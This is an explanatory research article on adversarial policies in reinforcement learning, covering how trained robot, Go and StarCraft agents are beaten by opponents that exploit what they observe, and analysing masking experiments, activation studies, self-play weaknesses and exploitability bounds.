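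*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 talk by Gleave, offers two explanations for the robot results, that the victims were stupid or that the attacks were strong. Later attacks on KataGo, a Go program that is superhuman when it searches ahead, largely answered the question. The talk reports that one adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, 973 of 1,000 when it examined 2,048 positions per move, and 36 of 50 when it examined 10 million. The adversary used less than 5% as much training as KataGo, and it loses to very weak human players.

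Search did make the victim harder to beat, as Gleave had predicted, but the attack clearly does not require a weak victim. However, unlike the robots, the Go adversary had the advantage of planning its moves by running the victim's network to predict the replies, which requires more access than playing games against the victim.

### Which side the adversary plays

Gleave's team chose to attack from the goalie's side, which wins by default, based on early trials. The team later improved its method considerably. Gleave told Filan that they ought to revisit the choice and that he didn't know whether the improved attack would work for a kicker.

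Filan suggested that a kicker also has less freedom to confuse its opponent, since it needs its legs to score. Gleave replied that the kicker could first crouch on all fours and behave strangely until the goalie fell, then get up and shoot before time ran out. But he thought this would be hard to train, because reinforcement learning is generally bad at finding policies that must do one thing and then another.

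In Sumo, neither wrestler wins by default. Adversaries had mixed success there with humanoids and none with ants, which is consistent with a default win helping adversaries a lot in the other games. But this is only a partial test, because a Sumo adversary must also stay on its feet.

Gleave also suspects that his training method misses other kinds of adversarial policy. Most changes to a random network bring it no closer to beating a capable victim, so a training run can easily miss a real weakness. Low adversary win rates, like those in Sumo Ants, are therefore weak evidence that a victim is safe.

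## Does the attack work through what the victim sees?

The runner in You Shall Not Pass falls over without being touched, which suggests that the blocker's pose confuses it. Videos can't confirm this, since the blocker's body writhing on the floor might also get in the runner's way. Gleave and colleagues tested the idea by hiding the blocker from the runner and replaying the contest.

### Hiding the opponent

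Gleave and colleagues replaced the part of the victim's observation that gives the opponent's position with constant values from a typical starting position, so the opponent appears never to move. This masked victim has the same weights and still senses its own joints and any contact with another body. The adversary had trained against the unmasked victim and got no further training against the masked one.

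If the adversary wins by physically obstructing the runner, masking should make the runner do worse, because it can't avoid an obstacle it can't see. If the adversary wins through what the runner observes, masking should help the runner. The table shows the percentage of games the blocker won.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47 | 78 |
| Adversarial blocker | 86 | 1 |

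Masking, which stops the runner from seeing its opponent, lowers its win rate against the normal blocker by 31 percentage points, as one would expect. Against the adversary, masking raises the runner's win rate by 85 points, to 99%.

The adversary therefore does very little to obstruct the runner physically. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports a separate reproduction in which a masked runner, unable to see the adversary, also won 99% of episodes against it. The runner did equally well against a blocker that moved at random and against one that exerted no force.

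Gleave gave Filan a similar explanation for Kick and Defend. The adversarial goalie isn't trying to save the ball, so a blindfolded kicker can do well against it by shooting in any direction, but the same kicker does terribly against a normal goalie.

### To look or not to look

The four win rates can be treated as payoffs in a small game. Before each episode, the runner chooses whether to play masked, and the other side chooses which blocker to send. Gleave and colleagues did not analyze this game, but the analysis needs only their win rates.

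No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the runner looks at its opponent, the other side should send the adversary. The runner should then play masked, the other side should respond with the normal blocker, and the runner should go back to looking. Both sides therefore have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose the runner looks with probability $p$. The two blockers then win with probability

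$$\text{normal: } 0.47p + 0.78(1-p) = 0.78 - 0.31p,$$

$$\text{adversary: } 0.86p + 0.01(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.85p.$$

The two win rates are equal when $1.16p = 0.77$, so $p = 77/116$, or about 66%, and both blockers then win about 57% of episodes. This mixture has a much better worst case than a runner that always looks, which can lose 86% of episodes, or one that always plays masked, which can lose 78%.

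In its best mixture, the other side sends the adversary with probability $31/116$, or about 27%. If a runner met the adversary in a larger share of its episodes than that, it would win more often by playing masked every time.

However, the 57% holds only if the other side is limited to these two blockers. The mixed runner is itself a fixed policy, so an attacker could train a new adversary against it. If that adversary won a share $a$ of episodes against the runner that looks and $b$ against the masked one, its overall win rate would be

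$$\frac{77a + 39b}{116}.$$

A blocker that beat the unmasked runner 86% of the time, as the adversary did, and the masked runner 78% of the time, as the normal blocker did, would win 83% of games overall. A blocker that never beat the masked runner could still win up to 66%, by always beating the unmasked one.

Guo and colleagues ran a related experiment in Kick and Defend. Their victim chose between two well-trained self-play policies with equal probability in each round. An adversary trained against this victim still won about 80% of the time, so random switching alone won't necessarily stop an attacker who can practise against it. The experiment doesn't test the mixture above, because neither policy was masked.

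### Why ranking the players fails

The adversary does far better than the normal blocker against one runner and far worse against the other, so no single ranking of the two blockers by strength holds against both runners.

Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Masking the runner raised the normal blocker's odds of winning from $0.47/0.53$ to $0.78/0.22$, a factor of about four. In a system like Elo, the masked runner is a weaker player, so the adversary's odds should rise by the same factor. The adversary should win 96% of episodes against the masked runner, but it won 1%.

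In slides about the work, Gleave and colleagues arrange the four policies in a ring, where each beats the next. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. The normal runner's win over the normal blocker is narrow, at 52% to 48%, and the rules may favour one role. But the ranking fails even without that result, because showing the failure only requires comparing how the two blockers do against the same runner.

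A game in which stronger policies reliably beat weaker ones is called transitive. Gleave told Filan that before the project he would have guessed that a penalty shootout was mostly transitive, apart from choices like whether to kick left or right. He also thinks that transitivity depends on which policies one considers, as well as on the game. His extreme example is a perfect player modified to resign whenever a classifier recognises one particular opponent. That opponent may be hopeless at the game but still beats a nearly perfect player. Gleave suspects that self-play training can accidentally leave small gaps with a similar effect.

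He knew of no good way to measure how far a set of policies departs from a simple ranking. One partial check is to train several agents from different random seeds and see whether they beat each other in cycles. A cycle would be a warning, but finding none would prove little because the agents cover only a small part of the possible policies. The check could miss a policy like the adversary, which plays nothing like the opponents that self-play produced.

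### When more information makes things worse

Gleave and colleagues contrast the masked runner's success with a principle about ideal reasoners, for which they cite a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. For a reasoner that updates its beliefs correctly, free information never lowers the expected result. If $u(a)$ is the payoff from action $a$ and $o$ is an observation, then

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid o]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

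The left-hand side is the expected payoff from choosing after seeing $o$, and the right-hand side is the best expected payoff from choosing without seeing it. Somebody who has seen $o$ can still take the action they would have chosen without it, so on average they can't do worse.

The inequality applies to a world that doesn't react to whether the reasoner looks, whereas an opponent can react. Even so, in a zero-sum game, a runner that can see the blocker could always play exactly as a masked runner would, so being able to look can't lower the result that an ideal runner can guarantee. The failure must therefore come from how this network uses what it sees.

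The network probably learned to rely on the opponent's pose because this helped against the blockers it practised with. It may never have faced a blocker whose pose was better ignored. Gleave and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because observing more improves an agent's ordinary play but also gives an adversary more to exploit. An ideal player would not face this trade-off.

### Blinding victims in five games

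Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in their other games, but say it is particularly clear in You Shall Not Pass. Guo and colleagues repeated the test in the four robot games and in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies to defeat each other. To blind the victim, they set the numbers describing the adversary to zero instead of using starting values. In each game, they tested one adversary trained with their own method and one trained with the original method. The table shows the victim's results before and after blinding, in percent.

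| Game | New attack: victim wins | New attack: wins or ties | Original attack: victim wins | Original attack: wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14 → 94 | 14 → 94 | 45 → 97 | 45 → 97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26 → 98 | 26 → 98 | 48 → 97 | 48 → 97 |
| Sumo Humans | 22 → 25 | 53 → 67 | 34 → 12 | 65 → 68 |
| Sumo Ants | 15 → 13 | 86 → 87 | 57 → 37 | 91 → 95 |
| StarCraft II | 1 → 4 | 2 → 24 | 18 → 65 | 64 → 98 |

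The first two games confirm the original finding. In the runner's game, the new attack was stronger because it better exploited what the runner saw. The runner that could see won 26% of episodes against the new adversary and 48% against the original kind, but the blinded runner did equally well against both.

The results were different in StarCraft II, where the blinded victim still lost 76% of its games against the new adversary, and most of its improvement came from ties. Guo and colleagues suggest that this adversary may win by playing better, not by confusing its opponent. Blinding helped much more against the adversary trained with the original method, raising the victim's wins from 18% to 65%, so the same victim can evidently lose to different adversaries for different reasons.

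In Sumo Humans, blinding the victim barely changed how often it lost to the original kind of adversary (35% before, 32% after), but the victim's wins fell from 34% to 12%. Guo and colleagues describe this as an increase in the adversary's win rate, but their table shows that only ties increased. They add that Gleave and colleagues had a similar result in Sumo, and that similarity makes the claim of a common trend across the games harder to accept.

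These numbers fit the suspicion that a kneeling wrestler succeeds partly because it is hard to topple, but they don't establish it. A runner can cross the line without knowing where the blocker is, whereas a wrestler has to find its opponent to knock it over. Blinding a wrestler may stop its opponent from confusing it but also leave it unable to find and topple that opponent, and the win rates can't separate the two effects.

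### A draw by jumping out of the ring

In Sumo Ants, blinding the victim made almost no difference to the new attack, because the attack had little to do with the victim. The videos show the adversarial ant jumping out of the arena, and Guo and colleagues had kept the original Sumo rule that a fall before any contact is a draw. Even a perfect wrestler could prevent such a draw only by reaching the adversary before it jumped. The adversary rarely won, but about 71% of episodes ended in a tie, and the victim won only 15%.

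The scoring explains why only the new adversary learned this trick. Each player loses 1,000 points for a draw, the same as for a defeat, so an ant rewarded only for its own score gains nothing by jumping out. The ant trained with the original method kept still. Guo and colleagues instead rewarded their adversary for the gap between its score and the victim's. A defeat then counts as −2,000, because the adversary loses 1,000 points and the victim gains 1,000, but a draw counts as 0. Under the changed rule that Gleave and colleagues used, jumping out would have lost the match.

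The trick also works about equally well against an ant the adversary didn't train on, avoiding defeat in 88% of episodes compared with 89% against the ant it did train on. In Kick and Defend, where the attack does depend on confusing the victim, the adversary avoided defeat in 91% of episodes against the victim it trained on and 70% against a different one. This comparison is useful because the masking result alone would fit any attack that doesn't rely on the victim's view of its opponent, including ordinary good wrestling.

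### A mask can break the victim

In the reproduction in *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, masking worked in You Shall Not Pass but failed in the other three games, where most masked victims did worse than before against their own adversaries. The article attributes the failures to the mask's design, since the victim in those games receives its opponent's position relative to its own.

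If the opponent starts 5 metres ahead and the victim walks 3 metres forward, a mask that keeps the opponent at its starting place would show it 2 metres ahead. A mask that keeps the distance constant would still show it 5 metres ahead, as if it were backing away at the victim's speed. According to the article, Gleave and colleagues used the first kind of mask, while the reproduction used the second.

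This may be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it, because Guo and colleagues also used constant numbers (all zeros) and their blinded kicker won at least 94% of its episodes. Something else about the reproduction, such as which numbers it masked, may have been responsible.

The masked kickers' losses to an adversary are no evidence about how the adversary works, because the mask ruined their play even against a harmless opponent. They scored against a motionless goalie in 1% of episodes or fewer, compared with 41% to 61% without the mask. The masked runner in You Shall Not Pass still won 99% of episodes against a motionless blocker, which makes that game the most trustworthy of these tests.

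### Why masking is a poor defence

The masking experiment shows that the runner falls because of what it observes about the blocker. It doesn't show which joint angles matter, or why the network responds to them so badly. The result also applies only to the adversaries tested. A blocker that trips the runner, as some later ones do, would not need the runner to see it.

Masking is a weak defence, though Gleave and colleagues present it under that heading in their slides, because the masked runner loses 78% of its episodes to a normal blocker. An attacker who knew about the mask could use that blocker without training anything. They could also train a new adversary against the masked runner, which can't react to an obstacle before hitting it, so the adversary might only need to lie down in the right place.

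A better runner would ignore its opponent's pose only when facing an adversary. With perfect detection, it would lose 1% of episodes to the adversary and still only 47% to the normal blocker. But each false alarm against the normal blocker would raise the chance of losing that episode by 31 percentage points, and each failure to detect the adversary would raise it by 85. The slides list detection as future work and suggest looking for unusual activity inside the victim's network.

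## Why do these observations make a trained victim fail?

The runner does far better once it can't see the adversary, so something about the adversary's pose must be making it fail. The pose may simply be unfamiliar, since neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike those they trained on. If unfamiliarity were enough, almost any strange behaviour should make the runner fail. Or the adversary may have found specific unfamiliar poses that cause errors in this victim.

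### Opponents that move at random or not at all

Gleave and colleagues tested whether strange observations alone make a victim fail. They used two untrained opponents, one that sends random commands to its joints and one that sends none. In You Shall Not Pass, each wins less than 1% of episodes, while the adversary wins 86%. The runner can evidently cope with a twitching or motionless blocker, so strangeness alone doesn't make it fail.

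The paper gives the same figure for Sumo, although a motionless ant does somewhat better. The Sumo figure for humanoids is weaker evidence than the runner's result, because a wrestler that moves at random falls before the victim has had much chance to make a mistake.

In Kick and Defend, untrained goalies win 30% to 50% of episodes. A result from Guo and colleagues suggests that this isn't just because the kickers are bad at scoring. The kicker they blinded won at least 94% of its episodes against adversaries that weren't trying to save the ball. If the other kickers are similar, many of their failures against an untrained goalie come from seeing it. Adversarial goalies win more often, in 79% to 93% of episodes, so unfamiliarity would then explain part of their success and their choice of movements would explain the rest.

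Gleave also reminded Filan that the victims had withstood random forces in OpenAI's tests. Those tests provide little evidence of how a victim responds to an opponent, because Bansal and colleagues replaced the victim's observations of the opponent with zeros.

A random baseline is even more important when the victims are a team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that making one member of a cooperative team act randomly can severely increase the team's failure rate. It criticises earlier work on an attack in which a few hijacked agents mislead the rest, for not showing that the team failed because it was misled. The team might have failed just because the hijacked agents had stopped helping.

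### What happens inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' activations. Two layers of 64 units each gave them 128 numbers per timestep, which they collected for 20,000 timesteps against each opponent. They then fitted a probability model to the activations from play against one normal opponent. The model is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a blend of 20 bell-shaped clouds:

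$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Here $x$ is the list of 128 activations, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ give the centre and shape of cloud $k$, and $w_k$ is that cloud's share of the data. The log-likelihood $\log p(x)$ is higher for activations that were more common against the normal opponent.

With 20 clouds, the model has about 168,000 adjustable numbers, because each cloud needs 128 for its centre and 8,256 for its shape. A model with that many can fit chance patterns in its data. Gleave and colleagues therefore held back some play against the same opponent when fitting the model, then calculated how probable that play was under it. They tried between 5 and 80 clouds, and 20 gave the best fit in most cases.

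Activations from play against the adversary had the lowest log-likelihood, with those from random play only slightly higher. Normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to scored almost as high as the held-back play, except in Sumo Humans, where they scored as low as random play. The normal wrestlers may have different styles, as Gleave told Filan that their win rates against one another varied a lot. A low log-likelihood in that game could therefore simply mean that the opponent is competent but unfamiliar. The same check isn't possible in You Shall Not Pass, which has only one normal blocker.

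In the interview, Gleave described random play as "much more likely" than the adversary's play, while the paper calls it only slightly more probable. Both descriptions could be fair, because a modest gap in log-likelihood can mean a large ratio of probabilities. A gap of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000.

### Why unusual activations don't explain the failure

The random blocker is the main problem for the idea that unusual activations make the runner lose. It makes the runner's activations almost as unusual as the adversary does, at least on the log scale, but it almost never wins. The runner might fail only when its activations pass a threshold between those two levels, but the study gives no evidence of one.

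Some of the victim's unusual activations may be a result of its failure rather than a cause. Its activations depend on its own body as well as its opponent's, and a runner that is falling over receives unusual readings from its own joints. This can't explain the unusual activations that a random blocker causes, because the runner nearly always beats that blocker.

The model's baseline for normal play is also narrow, because it comes from games against one fully trained opponent. The victims had practised against many old versions of their opponents, the earliest of which could hardly stand, so they may have found a fallen humanoid less novel than the log-likelihood suggests.

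Finally, a single log-likelihood score doesn't show what has changed. In a simplified case with one cloud and 128 independent directions, moving one standard deviation from the centre in every direction lowers the log-likelihood by 64, and so does moving 11.3 standard deviations in one direction. The first point is typical of the cloud, while the second has one extreme value. If the adversary works by driving one internal signal far beyond its usual range, the log-likelihood alone wouldn't reveal it.

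Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations using t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar data points close together. Each point is one timestep, with 5,000 timesteps per opponent. In the plot for kicker 2, the activations against the adversary, the random goalie and the normal goalie occupy clearly separate regions, and those against the adversary are the most spread out.

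The separation in the t-SNE plot agrees with the mixture model, but the spread is less reliable because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances and tends to even out dense and sparse regions. The plot also depends on a setting called perplexity, which roughly controls how many neighbours each point should stay near. Gleave and colleagues tried eight values and chose 250 because it gave the clearest picture.

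Guo and colleagues used the same tools to test whether two attacks disturb a victim in the same way. They fitted a second mixture model to the victim's activations against the original kind of adversary, then measured how likely the activations caused by their own adversary were under that model. They concluded that the two attacks exploit similar weaknesses in all the robot games except Sumo Ants, where their adversary jumps out of the ring. In StarCraft II, the activations were substantially different, and they took this as evidence that their attack exploits a different and more serious weakness. But the blinded victim still lost most of its StarCraft II games against their adversary, so the activations may differ just because the opponent was playing better.

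### Comparisons that come closer to a cause

Masking does not show how the network turns the blocker's pose into a fall. Comparing nearly identical situations would help, as would changing the activations directly to see whether the victim recovers. Researchers have done both with programs that play board games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary that gets the Go program KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win for most of the game, and this estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

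To find out why, the team compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed strongly in a few channels, which are groups of units that compute the same feature across the board. The team then compared the original network with one trained on ring positions to resist the attack. On the complete ring, the two networks differed in a similar way at layer 26.

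The Go experiment is better evidence than the robot study because its two positions are almost equally unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. A similar test for the runner would compare its activations on two poses that differ in one joint angle. But the Go experiment shows only where the network's response changes, and the team describes it as a starting point for a more detailed explanation.

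An example of changing the activations comes from chess, in work without adversarial opponents. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the program Leela Chess Zero gets wrong. They read out which move each layer of the network favoured and found that the correct move often appeared in the middle layers before later layers overrode it. The network's look-ahead worked normally in these cases, but its later layers increasingly favoured safe play over aggression.

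When they steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way, which is evidence that the preference caused the errors. Neither Gleave and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report a similar experiment on the robots.

### Useful cues pushed too far

Gleave's best guess, as he told Filan, is that self-play teaches a victim to use any cue that helps it win, including cues that an opponent can easily manipulate. A kicker might learn that the direction a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, and step the other way before shooting. A goalie could exaggerate this cue far beyond what a normal goalie would produce by putting its limbs in an extreme position. The kicker might then overdo its usual response and lose its balance.

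A made-up example shows why random movement would rarely have this effect. Suppose the cue is the sum of 16 joint readings, each either −1 or +1, and the kicker falls if the sum reaches 12. A goalie with randomly set joints reaches 12 only if at least 14 readings are +1, which happens in 137 of the 65,536 possible poses, or about 0.2%. An adversary that learns to set every joint to +1 gets a sum of 16 every time. Most random poses may be just as unfamiliar to the kicker, but their positive and negative readings largely cancel out.

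The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against a mixture of adversarial and normal blockers, and it learned to resist the adversary but lost somewhat more often to the normal blocker. They suggest that the original runner may have relied on features that help against normal blockers but are easy to manipulate. However, further training can make a network worse at an old task for other reasons. A more direct test would be to limit the victim's internal signals to their normal range and see whether it stays upright. Gleave said he didn't think anyone had a great understanding of the cause yet.

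The Go failure may be of a different kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that strong Go programs fail to represent ring shapes that amateur players easily learn to recognise. If so, the programs lack a useful feature rather than having one that responds too strongly. Findings about KataGo therefore don't establish why the robots fail.

### Why self-play leaves such weaknesses

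Whatever the mechanism, the weakness is surprising after so much competitive training. Self-play is supposed to approach an equilibrium, and no adversary could make an equilibrium policy do worse on average than it does when both sides play the equilibrium (the value of the game).

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, cite a proof that self-play converges to an equilibrium if the learning algorithm eventually finds a best response. They note that it may not find one, because training can cycle or get stuck, or because the network may be unable to represent the best policy.

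In practice, self-play also spends little time searching for a best response. Gleave said that the attack trains against one fixed victim for up to 20 million timesteps, while self-play might change both players after about 100,000. Each player therefore improves only slightly against its current opponent before that opponent changes. Gleave suspects that many of these improvements just exploit a silly bug in the current opponent.

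Another problem is that self-play tests a policy only against the opponents that arise during training, a small part of all possible policies. This may be why some of OpenAI's agents became tuned to specific opponents, which Bansal and colleagues saw when they trained agents for very long. The win rates also oscillated as each side adapted to changes in the other.

A blind spot can therefore last if both players share it. In symmetric games, an agent that trains against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot. In games with different roles, two agents that train only with each other can develop a shared blind spot, and training doesn't push either agent to fix it until the other exploits it.

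One of the two main ways self-play can fail to reach an equilibrium is by cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game of the kind they study splits into a transitive part, in which a single skill rating determines the results, and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out. In their simplest cyclic game, each agent is a point on a disc, and agent $v$ scores $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$ against agent $w$.

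If the disc has radius 1 and training starts at $(1, 0)$, repeatedly moving to the best response gives

$$(1,0) \to (0,-1) \to (-1,0) \to (0,1) \to (1,0).$$

Each new agent beats the previous one by 1 point, the largest possible margin, but the fourth agent loses to the first by the same margin. After four rounds of apparent improvement, training is back where it began. The safe choice is the centre of the disc, which ties with every agent, but this process never reaches it.

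The other possibility is the local equilibrium that Gleave suspected. Suppose a standing blocker wins 47% of its episodes, and wins fewer if it leans or crouches a little. Ordinary training will keep it standing, even if a very different policy of staying on the floor would win 86%.

The normal opponent did not improve with further training, which favours this second explanation for the robots. If the opponent and the victim had been partway round a cycle, the opponent should have improved with more training against a fixed victim.

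### Evidence from other agents trained by self-play

Self-play doesn't always leave a weakness that an attacker can find. Czempin and Gleave trained five victims by self-play in Laser Tag, a game in which two players move around a grid and try to tag each other with a beam of light. They attacked each victim with three adversaries. The victims had learned by the same method from different random seeds, but some were robust and others weren't, so chance in a victim's training seems to matter a lot. The adversaries trained for up to 50 million timesteps, twice as long as the victims, which makes it less likely than after a shorter run that attacks failed because the adversaries were weak.

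Tseng and colleagues tested a rival explanation in Go, that the weakness came from the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Like KataGo, it learned through self-play, and it reached about the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move.

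A Go program built without convolutions was still vulnerable to the ring attack. An adversary adapted to this program won 78% of games, even though the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The adversary trained against KataGo, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the new program when the program searched fewer positions. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole cause.

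Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining possible cause, but they also mention deep learning in general and say that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. To isolate the effect of self-play, researchers would have to keep the network the same and change only how it is trained.

### What a successful adversary proves

A successful attack can put a number on the weakness without explaining it. Take a victim with policy $\pi$ and an adversary $a$. The best response $b(\pi)$ hurts the victim at least as much as $a$ does, so $v(\pi, b(\pi)) \le v(\pi, a)$. Subtracting both sides from the value of the game, $v^*$, gives

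$$v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)) \;\ge\; v^* - v(\pi, a).$$

The left-hand side is the victim's true shortfall, and the right-hand side is a lower bound that an attacker can estimate by playing.

The calculation is simplest in Sumo because both players have the same role. If a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, and neither side of the ring has an advantage, then $v^*$ is ½. Wrestler 1 scores about 0.12 against its adversary, so its shortfall is at least 0.38. Wrestler 3, which ties a third of its episodes, has a shortfall of at least 0.1. These numbers are rough because the wrestlers' results against copies of themselves suggest that one side may have an advantage.

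In You Shall Not Pass, nobody knows $v^*$, because the rules may favour one role. It is still possible to bound the combined shortfall of the runner and the normal blocker, because their equilibrium win rates must add up to 1. Timbers and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to measure exploitability without knowing the value of the game. The runner wins at most 14% of episodes against its best response, since the adversary already holds it to that. The normal blocker wins at most 47% against its own best response, because that is how often it beats the existing runner. The combined shortfall is therefore at least

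$$1 - 0.14 - 0.47 = 0.39.$$

The bound doesn't show how much the runner's own weakness contributes to its losses. The game could favour blockers so heavily that even an ideal runner would lose 86% of its episodes, and the normal blocker would then be the weak player. The win rates alone don't rule this out, but it seems unlikely because the masked runner beats the adversary 99% of the time.

The true shortfall may also be much larger than the bound. Timbers and colleagues tested their method of learning a best response on simple poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. One of these policies always calls, meaning it matches every bet and never raises or folds. Against it, the learned opponent achieved only 69% of the possible exploitation, while a simple hand-designed rule achieved 99%.

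## Does it matter how much of the observation the opponent controls?

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers. Gleave and colleagues proposed that victims of adversarial policies are similarly more vulnerable when the adversary can set more numbers in the victim's observation. In the robot games, these numbers describe the opponent's pose. MuJoCo uses 24 numbers for a humanoid's pose and 15 for an ant's, with one for each motorised joint, three for the torso's position and four for its orientation.

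An adversary might do better if it controls more numbers in the observation. In the earlier example, a kicker fell if the sum of the goalie's joint readings, each −1 or +1, got too large. With $n$ readings, an adversary can reach a sum of $n$, while random readings typically give a sum of about $\sqrt{n}$ in size. The adversary's sum is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, which is 4.9 times for a humanoid's 24 readings and 3.9 times for an ant's 15. By this estimate, a humanoid should be only a somewhat better body to attack with than an ant.

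### Humanoids and ants

Sumo has the same rules for both bodies, so Gleave and colleagues used it as their test. The adversaries won 44% to 87% of episodes against the humanoid victims but only 6% to 11% against the ants. The difference is in the predicted direction but much larger than the calculation above suggests. However, a small difference in the cue could produce a large difference in win rate if a victim falls only past some threshold.

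The two bodies also differ in how easily they fall. Gleave told Filan that an ant, with four legs and a low centre of mass, stays up even if it just applies a constant force at each joint, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. A confused humanoid falls over and loses, but a confused ant may just stand there, which does it no harm until an opponent pushes it. Normal ants do push, and they win 42% to 48% of episodes against these victims. The ant result could therefore mean that the victims are hard to confuse, or that confusing them doesn't win the match.

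In the reproduction reported in *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the adversarial ants seem to have been barely more effective than an ant that never moved. The victims won 60% to 69% of episodes against the adversaries trained against them, which hardly moved, and 60% to 71% against the motionless ant.

There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. Gleave's team tuned the PPO settings on two humanoid games but not on ants, so the attack may have been weaker there. The ant victims may also have had more useful practice, since even beginner ants make reasonable opponents. And the number of dimensions clearly isn't the only factor, because adversaries in all three humanoid games control the same 24 dimensions but win from 44% to 93% of episodes.

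In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained adversaries with the help of a second network that learns to imitate the victim, and tested them in the same four games. They report higher rates of winning or tying than earlier attacks. In Sumo Ants, a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the victim was fooled, so this measure alone can't settle whether the ants are really robust. For example, the adversarial ant of Guo and colleagues got a draw by jumping out of the ring.

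### A match between different bodies

Filan suggested separating the two explanations by having an adversarial ant wrestle a humanoid victim. The existing results cover only two of the four possible pairings.

| | Humanoid victim (falls easily) | Ant victim (stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid adversary (24 numbers) | Adversary wins 44–87% | Not tested |
| Ant adversary (15 numbers) | Not tested | Adversary wins 6–11% |

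If ant adversaries could make humanoids fall about as often as humanoid adversaries do, controlling 15 numbers of the observation would be enough, and the stability of the ant victims would explain the original result. If they couldn't, the dimensionality hypothesis would be more plausible. The other missing pairing, a humanoid adversary against an ant victim, would show whether controlling 24 numbers is enough to beat a stable body.

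Gleave liked the idea but pointed out that OpenAI had released no agents trained for mixed matches, so his team would have had to train its own. The new victims would need practice against the other body, or every opponent would be unfamiliar to them. The experiment would also need a normal ant and a masked victim for comparison, because an ant might beat a humanoid just by being low and hard to move.

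Even this match would change more than the number of dimensions, because an ant also pushes differently from a humanoid. Gleave said the two differences are hard to separate in robotics, where bodies with more joints are generally harder to control.

### Adding messages to a simple game

In a study of whether training against many opponents makes victims more robust, Czempin and Gleave found a cleaner way to vary how much of the observation the opponent controls. They took a game in which the attack failed and let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game.

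The game is Simple Push. Two players move around a plane that contains two landmarks in random places. One landmark is the target and the other is a decoy, and only one of the players, the defender, knows which is which. The other player, the aggressor, wants to be close to the target and to keep the defender away from it. Its reward is roughly

$$R_{\text{aggressor}} = d_{\text{defender}} - d_{\text{aggressor}},$$

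where each $d$ is that player's distance from the target. The defender receives the negative of this, which makes the game zero-sum. (In the original version, the defender's reward depended only on its own distance.)

The aggressor has to work out which landmark is the target by watching the defender. Suppose the landmarks are 2 units apart and the defender is standing on the target. An aggressor that also goes to the target gets 0, and one that goes to the decoy gets −2, so an aggressor that guesses averages −1.

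In 2020, Gleave told Filan that he expected games of this type to be hard to attack, because an adversary that is a point on a plane controls only two coordinates. He was right about the plain version of Simple Push. Czempin and Gleave trained adversaries in both roles, and neither did better than the opponents from self-play.

Czempin and Gleave then added the messages. At each timestep a player picks one message from a fixed set, and the other player observes it. With 50 possible messages, the observation grows by 50 numbers, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. The messages don't move anything or change any rewards. They tried sets of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 1,000 messages. The attack worked with 50 or more and failed with fewer than 25, which leaves the result for 25 unclear.

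Czempin and Gleave used 50 messages for the main experiments, with victims that had trained for 25 million timesteps. After the same amount of training, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much on average as the normal defender. The attack was much weaker when the adversary played the aggressor, which needed about 20 million timesteps just to match the normal one. They suspect this is because the aggressor depends on watching its opponent, so a defender can mislead it. That can't be the full explanation, since the aggressor also has to watch the defender in plain Simple Push, where the attack failed.

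The experiment avoids the main problem with the ants, because the bodies, the physics and the goal stay the same. But training took longer and became less stable as the number of messages grew, and if this affected the victims, those with more messages may have been worse players in general. Comparing the adversary with a normal opponent helps check for this, since a generally weak victim should do badly against both.

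### Why an ideal victim would ignore the messages

In a zero-sum game, a player has no reason to send messages that would help its opponent, so an ideal victim can ignore them without loss. Let $v$ be the victim's return in plain Simple Push when both sides play the equilibrium. With messages added, the victim can still guarantee $v$ by playing its old equilibrium policy and ignoring the messages. The opponent can still keep the victim from getting more than $v$ by playing its own old policy and always sending the same message. The value of the game is therefore still $v$, so anything an adversary gains by sending messages must come from a flaw in the victim's policy.

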